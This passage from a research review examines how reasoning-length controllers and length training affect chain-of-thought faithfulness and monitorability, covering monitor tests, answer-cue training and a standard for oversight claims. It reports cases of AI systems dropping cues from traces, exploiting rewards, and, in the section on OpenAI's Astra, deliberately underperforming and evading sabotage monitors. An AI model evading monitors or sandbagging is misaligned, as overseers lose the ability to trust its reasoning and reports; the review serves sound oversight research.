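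The wording of a trace may not reveal this uncertainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin et al., 2026) compared how decisive each reasoning step sounded with several estimates of the model's internal confidence. Reasoning training didn't bring the two closer. The estimates also disagreed substantially on the same traces, so it is unclear what the wording should match.

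A model's traces can mislead the predictors before the model has had any length training. In one case, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, which was low for the first and medium for the second. Olmo 3 answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. In its trace for the first patient, it set genetic risk aside and concluded that glucose was the main factor. All three predictors wrongly predicted "no" for the second patient after reading that trace, but all three were right without it.

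When the change in the question changed the model's answer, the original models' traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In 10 of the 15 trained settings, the traces lowered it by another 3 to 8 points. An overseer most needs to know which detail mattered in these cases, so the average score makes the traces look more useful for this purpose than they are.

### Detecting a planted influence

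Monitorability was better preserved. In one test, the model helped a user with a decision after seeing signs of the user's views, either in a short profile or in material such as emails and browsing history. In the other test, a medical question came with a sentence favouring a wrong option, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer." The monitor was DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 2026.

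When the cue was the user's views, no trained model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08, even though some traces were 70% shorter. Admitting this kind of influence takes only a sentence, and even the shortest traces opened by summarising the user's profile and connecting it to the answer, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects."

On the medical questions, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a 512-token target lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some traces no longer mentioned the cue. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor found no mention of it in the traces of 40% of responses, up from 6%. Other traces mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming a medical argument, and the share of these rose from 11% to 37% with Qwen3-4B. Under the monitor's instructions, such a mention counts as a failure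 to reveal the cue's influence, although a suspicious reader would still see the cue.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends on how far training compresses a trace relative to the original model's, rather than on its absolute length. The correlation between compression and the loss of monitorability was 0.68. They also note that Olmo 3 with the 512-token target scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune scored 0.83 despite writing shorter traces. That comparison is weak evidence, because the two differ in much more than compression, and Olmo 3 was the model that L1 had damaged.

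A monitor can also catch the same share of influenced answers as before but miss more of them, because training can make the model easier to influence. Training Olmo 3 with the group-relative penalty increased one medical cue's effect on the probability of the wrong answer from 25 to 39 percentage points.

The monitor's instructions also quoted the cue, an advantage overseers usually lack, so it only had to decide whether the trace treated that cue as a reason. When a monitor has to judge the quality of the reasoning itself, the full trace may not be enough. In the code-security tests by Li and colleagues, the jury of models exactly matched the human assessment for only 42% of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's analyses, even though the jury also had the reference answer. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched the human assessment for 53%.

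Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise two other studies of length penalties, which reached different conclusions. MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to exploit their reward by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. None of this evidence covers long tasks in which a model uses tools and takes actions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried a benchmark of that kind, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to be evaluated.

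### From trained models to external controllers

Training changes a model's weights as well as the length of its traces, so these results may not apply to an external controller. The L1 models help separate the two effects because each model's three settings differ only in the number in the prompt.

Extra length had no consistent effect on faithfulness. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B wrote about six times as much with the 3,000-token target as with the 512-token target, but its faithfulness score on the prediction tasks fell from 30.6% to 25.3%. Qwen3-4B wrote about five times as much, and its score rose by less than 2 points. Length did affect monitorability. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B's monitorability dropped a little with the 3,000-token target and much more with the shorter ones.

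Cutting a trace with a controller may have a different effect from prompting the model for a short one. *Budget Internalization* reports that training Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, to answer within 4,000 tokens seems to compress the reasoning itself. Forcing the trained model to use more tokens didn't restore the benefit the original model got from thinking longer. But budget forcing leaves the text before the cut unchanged, so it should preserve an acknowledgement near the start, like the summaries of the user's profile, and remove one that would have come later.

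No published study seems to have tested that prediction by applying budget forcing, AlphaOne or an early-exit rule and then measuring faithfulness or monitorability. The closest evidence comes from providers' own thinking settings. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes yes-or-no questions that one version of a model refused to answer for lack of information. With a 64,000-token thinking setting, the model wrote a longer trace and invented reasons to answer yes or no. These cases show that extra reasoning can make a trace less faithful, but not how often this happens.

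*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more thinking makes models less susceptible to irrelevant details, using 30 decision problems and requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens. The number of tokens the models used bore little relation to these limits. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 reasoning tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens each model actually used, and found no model whose bias reliably fell as it thought longer.

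A one-line instruction to restate every number before answering did look promising against anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Anchoring fell on all five problems that tested for it, though with so few problems the result could be chance ($p = 0.057$). Kraishan didn't measure faithfulness, but the results matter to an overseer who hopes that a longer trace means the model's reasoning has corrected for a misleading cue.

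Providers can also shorten the text after the model has written it, by showing users a summary instead of the raw trace. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor needs and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They argue this from first principles and haven't tested it.

### What OpenAI reports about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that its monitorability had declined. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its own reasoning trace better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely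 from adversarial tests like these, and that Astra otherwise broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

The overview doesn't attribute the decline to shorter traces or to any other cause. A passage from Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, suggests that length can't be the whole explanation. It reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had become harder to monitor only because it wrote less, the gap should mostly disappear at equal output lengths.

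Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation per token. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all, though they didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Token counts from looped models would also be harder to compare with those from ordinary models, since the same number of tokens could involve much more unwritten computation.

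OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a trace is most useful for oversight when the model can't do the task without writing out its work. Even then, the written work can be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models often reach correct answers through invalid traces, especially on harder problems, even though its experiments gave them no reason to hide anything.

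## Whether a controller can be trusted when the trace is unfaithful

An unfaithful trace can mislead an overseer without affecting a controller. How much a controller depends on faithfulness is determined mostly by what information it uses. A ceiling of 2,000 tokens ends the thinking phase at that point whether or not the text accurately describes the model's reasoning. But a rule that stops when the model seems to have reached its answer can stop too early or too late if the text misrepresents the model's progress.

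### Four things a controller can read

Most controllers count tokens and watch for particular words, examine the text or trial answers, or read the model's activations. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) instead trains models to write special cues for a controller to use.

| What the controller reads | Examples | What has to be true | What an unfaithful trace breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
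| Token counts and markers | Budget forcing, AlphaOne, NoWait | The model reacts to inserted, blocked and banned tokens as it did in tests | Only the belief that the model used the extra tokens to work on the problem |
| The text or trial answers | DEER, Dynasor | The answer so far is a good guide to the final one | Rules that rely on the text, which can state an answer long after the model has settled on it |
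| Activations | HiddenStop, adaptive steering | The pattern that the software looks for also holds on new questions | Little directly, though the text influences the activations |
| Trained cues | Behavior Cue Reasoning | The model writes each cue when the matching behaviour occurs | The whole method, if the cues are false |

Some controllers, such as LearnStop, combine several of these and can inherit the weaknesses of each.

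A misleading trace poses little risk to controllers that only count tokens, but these controllers are crude. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) compared length cutoffs on finished traces from two years of AIME problems. In both years, a cutoff of 12,000 words gave better results than no cutoff, but much lower cutoffs quickly made results worse. The paper concludes that length alone can't distinguish a productive long trace from an unproductive one.

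A controller can try to make that distinction by reading the text. *TERMINATOR* (2026) looks for the place where the model's final answer first appears in the trace. Words such as "hmm", "okay" and "another" occur at different rates before and after that place, and the software can detect the change. But the place where an answer first appears may not be the point at which the model commits to it.

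Trial answers avoid some of this problem because the software prompts the model for an answer instead of searching the text for one. But they may also make oversight harder, because a model that has found a shortcut can often give its answer early, which is the assumption behind TRACE. If its trial answers are also confident and consistent, DEER and Dynasor will end its trace sooner than if it had solved the problem without the shortcut, leaving the overseer less text to inspect. This follows from how the stopping rules work, but there seems to be no published test of it.

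Controllers that read activations don't rely on the trace, but they depend on a probe that may not work on new questions. Braun and colleagues trained probes to recognise wrong answers on one benchmark and tested them on three others. The linear probe and small neural networks had average AUROCs of 0.75–0.82 on the original benchmark and 0.60–0.69 on the others. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, lost only 1 to 4 points.

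A probe may also depend indirectly on the text. In the code-security tests by Li and colleagues, probes detected whether a trace contained particular steps of the analysis, such as identifying a vulnerability, with average AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98. A classifier given only the words did about as well. If a probe has learned to recognise wording, misleading text could cause it to give wrong results too.

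### Control without faithfulness

Inserted tokens can change how long a model thinks without being true or even meaning anything, because they only have to affect what the model writes next. For example, rows of dots improved DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations. An operator can measure such effects by running the controller on questions with known answers and counting the tokens and the right answers. Dong and colleagues calibrated their risk limit this way.

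Unfaithful text can even be a good place for a controller to cut a trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li and colleagues cut traces at confabulated steps, where the text continues but the probability of the correct answer barely changes. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same traces at random steps. Removing text that only looks like deliberation evidently hurts accuracy less than removing other text. A controller couldn't copy this method directly, because the researchers found the steps by tracking the probability of the correct answer, and that answer is unknown in ordinary use.

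The argument against relying on such results is that an operator may want more than accuracy. Suppose a company requires a model to think for at least 3,000 tokens before it approves a large payment, so that it weighs the evidence. There is no answer key to check the decision against. If the model settles on "approve" within 100 tokens and spends the other 2,900 defending that decision, the controller has enforced the minimum, but the company has gained only a longer justification, which may make a bad decision look well considered.

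A defender of the controller can reply that deliberation doesn't require a truthful trace either, only that the answer depend on the added text. Researchers can test this by changing the text. Scalena and colleagues did so, and their results suggest that the model was still using some of the text after the commitment boundary. Emmons and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues discuss, make the related argument that monitoring a model in use depends more on monitorability than on faithfulness.

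This reply is right that faithfulness isn't the only thing worth testing, but a model that depends on the text is deliberating only in a weak sense. It can depend on a bad argument, or become confused when someone changes the numbers in the text. An experiment on many traces also gives only an average, so to learn whether the extra 2,900 tokens mattered for one payment, the company would have to repeat the experiment on that payment's trace.

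An operator who wants to save tokens on tasks with checkable answers does not need the trace to be faithful. A company that claims the model considered a decision carefully would need to show that the decision depended on the added reasoning and that a monitor can tell good reasoning from bad, and a token count is not evidence of either.

### Setting the length makes it harder to read

A controller also interferes with the use of length as a signal. In this invented example, a model answers eight questions, and an overseer uses trace length to pick out the wrong answers:

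| Controller | Lengths of correct traces | Lengths of wrong traces | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 | 2,200, 3,000, 3,500, 4,000 | 0.94 |
| Ceiling of 2,000 tokens | 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,000 | 2,000, 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 | 0.75 |
| Exactly 3,000 tokens | All 3,000 | All 3,000 | 0.50 |

There are 16 ways to pair a wrong trace with a correct one. Without a controller, the wrong trace is longer in 15 of them. With the ceiling, it is longer in eight and the same length in the other eight. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 12/16. When every trace has the same length, the overseer can only guess. The example assumes that the controller changes no answers, but cutting the correct 2,500-token trace at 2,000 tokens might make its answer wrong.

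A token ceiling removes the most information from trace length on hard questions. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, correct answers took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. A ceiling of 4,000 would not affect a typical easy trace, but it would cut typical hard traces to the same length.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports figures that fit this pattern. The correlation between length and accuracy was −0.44 for a model trained with a 2,048-token limit and −0.36 for one trained with a 1,024-token limit. The tighter limit may have hidden some differences in length, but the two models also learned different ways of reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence.

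Training a model toward a target length can also make length a less reliable signal. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, warns that a model rewarded for reaching an exact length can pad its reasoning with repetition. A short trace is ambiguous too, because the request may have been obvious or the model may have guessed a popular query without using the input.

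Other controllers change what the length of a trace measures. Under DEER, length reflects when the model became confident enough in a trial answer, not when it would have stopped on its own. Steering can also make the wording of a trace unreliable as a signal. When Braun and colleagues shifted a model's activations toward uncertainty, it hesitated and lost confidence even on simple questions, so an overseer who counted words of doubt would be measuring the effect of the steering.

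One way to keep the signal is to record where the model first generates an end-of-thinking token. A controller that enforces a minimum length already has to detect this token to block it, so recording its position would take almost no extra computation. If the controller hasn't intervened before then, this position is the length the trace would have had without it. In the example with exactly 3,000 tokens, using this position would restore the AUROC to 0.94, because the only traces that reach 3,000 tokens without generating an end-of-thinking token are wrong.

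A log is less useful under a ceiling because it can't show how long a cut trace would have been, but it can still record which traces the software cut. In the example, that would separate the correct trace that ended naturally at 2,000 tokens from the five that the software cut there, and raise the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.88. With AlphaOne, the log would be misleading because the inserted "wait"s change the trace before the model first tries to stop.

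No published study seems to have tested such a log, so the case for it is inferred from how budget forcing works. Even a perfect log would only restore the usual, limited value of length as a signal.

Instead of using length, an overseer could measure effort by cutting the trace short and forcing an answer, but this is often done by inserting the end-of-thinking token, which the controllers also rely on. Koh and colleagues found that a model may keep reasoning after that token. If it does, an answer forced after 10% of the trace could draw on more reasoning than that 10% contains. The measure would then underestimate effort, and a method such as TRACE could mistake an honest response for a hack. This is also an inference. Allowing only a few tokens for the forced answer should reduce the problem.

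### Teaching a model to announce its answer

Cui and colleagues wanted an overseer to be able to follow a model's current answer without interpreting its reasoning. They used an answer cue to introduce the model's best answer so far, a continue cue to introduce more reasoning, and a stop cue to end the thinking phase.

They made the training data from ordinary traces:

1. Divide each trace into steps at the blank lines.
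2. Cut the trace after each step, add "I'm out of time and need to answer!" and the end-of-thinking token, and record the model's answer.
3. Insert this answer into the trace after an answer cue, but only where it differs from the last answer inserted.
4. After each inserted answer, add a continue cue or a stop cue, depending on whether the reasoning goes on.
5. Train the model to imitate the resulting traces.

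In the jacket example, the trained model would announce $45 near the start, continue, and announce $42 once it had done the calculation.

Prompting and reinforcement learning had failed to produce this behaviour because models tend to stick to an answer that already appears in the trace. In one test, an ordinary model received 100 unfinished traces. Each contained an announced answer and the reasoning that had led the trained model to a different answer. The ordinary model repeated the announced answer 73% of the time. Announcing an answer can therefore influence the reasoning that follows, at least in a model without this training.

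Cui and colleagues trained two open models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, and tested them on AIME 2025 and in two other environments. In Cookingworld, a text game, the model gathers ingredients and prepares a meal. In Hazardworld, it collects objects on a grid while avoiding hazards such as water or lava. The training didn't lower either model's score in any environment, and it raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 62.5% to 69.2%.

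To test control, the researchers took 200 points per model where the model would have written a continue or stop cue and swapped it for the other. These are the rates at which the models obeyed:

| Environment | Continue: Qwen3-8B | Continue: GLM-Z1-9B | Stop: Qwen3-8B | Stop: GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30.9% | 34.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Cookingworld | 84.0% | 75.5% | 55.0% | 63.5% |
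| Hazardworld | 97.0% | 87.0% | 100% | 98.0% |

The paper's claim that the models reliably follow enforced cues is too strong. On AIME, they did not follow about two thirds of the forced continue cues. The measure may undercount compliance, because it required a model to announce another answer before it stopped. But even when Qwen3-8B did follow the cue, the added tokens never changed its answer, while GLM-Z1-9B changed its answer in 16% of cases.

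### Saving tokens and avoiding hazards

The overseer was another copy of Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. On AIME and Cookingworld, it could answer only "continue" or "stop". Cui and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on finished traces. They rewarded it for stopping a successful trace once the model had reached its final answer, and for stopping an unsuccessful one at any point. Stopping earlier earned a bonus of up to 20%.

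The overseer learned to do this when the software consulted it at each answer cue, but training broke down when the software consulted it after every reasoning step. On AIME, the researchers also tested a version that hid the reasoning and gave the overseer only the announced answers and the number of lines between them. This version saved up to 50% of the tokens that a perfect overseer would have saved.

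The overseer that saw the full text learned to stop just before the model would have stopped anyway, and it was much worse at ending unsuccessful traces than the one without the text, which had to rely on how the answers changed. Withholding the text is a promising design for unfaithful traces because the overseer can't be misled by reasoning it doesn't see. The evidence is still limited, because each overseer was trained only once and judged finished traces instead of controlling a model as it wrote.

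In Hazardworld, an overseer had to classify actions as safe or unsafe. A language model did this poorly, scoring an F1 of at most 66% with cues and 49% without. Rules based on the outcomes of earlier games scored 99.5%. Cui and colleagues then used these rules to check every action that Qwen3-8B announced. If Qwen3-8B's final choice was unsafe, the software replaced it with the last safe action announced, or with no action.

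The success rate rose from 46% to 96% in one run through 30 test scenarios. In over 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe action, the software found a safe action that the model had announced earlier. But the average reward, before any penalty for breaking the safety limits, fell from 4.64 to 3.99. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the cues, because the comparison doesn't include a simpler controller that uses the same rules to block unsafe actions but ignores earlier suggestions.

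### Are the cues faithful?

Cui and colleagues write that their method "side steps the issue of faithfulness" because the model states its current answer directly. But that statement could also be unfaithful, since the model might state one answer while its activations favour another. They didn't test for this.

The training data gives a specific reason for doubt, because the announced answers imitate forced answers. Mo and colleagues found that forced answers early in a trace often depend on the forcing phrase. An early answer cue may therefore show how the model responds to one phrase about running out of time, rather than what it has concluded.

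The Hazardworld result doesn't depend on the cues being faithful, because the rules check the action itself, and a safe action is safe whatever the model's reason for announcing it. The token savings do depend on faithful cues, since an overseer that sees only the announced answers will stop the reasoning at the wrong time if those answers are misleading.

None of the tests involved a model that was trying to deceive the overseer. As a precaution, Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the overseer but not on the reasoning model, because rewarding a model for how its trace looks to a monitor can teach it to hide bad behaviour. They also caution that the cues are learned habits rather than guarantees, and that a company could use them to steer a model without telling its users.

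### What a claim of trustworthy control should document

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li and colleagues propose a standard for reporting what claims a trace can support. They distinguish four properties: visibility, faithfulness, monitorability and mechanistic localisability. Reasoning is visible if an observer can see it. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor detects it better than a simple baseline does, and mechanistically localisable if researchers can find a small part of the model that they can alter to change the behaviour predictably.

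Evidence for one of these properties doesn't establish another. The monitor succeeded in the test of false expert endorsements, but seven attempts to locate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour failed. In the code-security tests, removing the activation direction associated with identifying a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the direction matters ($p = 0.051$), but the jury of models still judged the analyses poorly.

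Under the proposed standard, each claim comes with a "licensing statement". It specifies the property, the models and tasks, the monitor, the baseline and the source of the evidence, which may be activations, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, or an explanation written for users. It also lists every link the claim needs from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict. Each link is supported, unsupported or assumed. A claim is licensed if all its links are supported, not licensed if any is unsupported, and conditionally licensed if some are assumed and the rest supported.

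Li and colleagues give the example of a university that checks whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority. Their evidence justifies using the monitor to flag answers in cases like those tested, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. Before treating the final answer as based on the stated reasoning, the university would need someone to test whether it is.

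A "supported" label doesn't establish that access to the trace helped. The example marks the monitor's link as supported because the monitor got all 22 cases right, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. To find out whether access to the trace was worth having, a company would need to compare the monitor with that rule.

Li and colleagues argue that stronger monitors won't make the standard unnecessary, because a better monitor can establish monitorability but not faithfulness. Validating a better monitor also requires better evidence, because agreement with human reviewers can't confirm the accuracy of a monitor that is more accurate than they are. For a claimed security flaw, Li and colleagues suggest running the exploit to see whether it works.

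The standard doesn't cover controllers, but it would need only one more link, from the software's intervention to what the model does next. Here is how three claims about Behavior Cue Reasoning on AIME would fare:

| Claim | Evidence for the link | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A forced stop cue makes the model close its thinking phase | Both models obeyed every time | Licensed for the cases tested |
| A forced continue cue makes Qwen3-8B reconsider its answer | It obeyed 30.9% of the time and never changed its answer | Not licensed |
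| The answer cue shows the answer the model currently favours | The researchers assumed this | Conditionally licensed |

Li and colleagues ask for every assumed link to come with a test. For the answer cue, researchers could stop the trained model each time it announces an answer, use two or three different phrases to force an answer, and count how often all the forced answers match the announced one. A probe trained without forced answers would provide a separate check.
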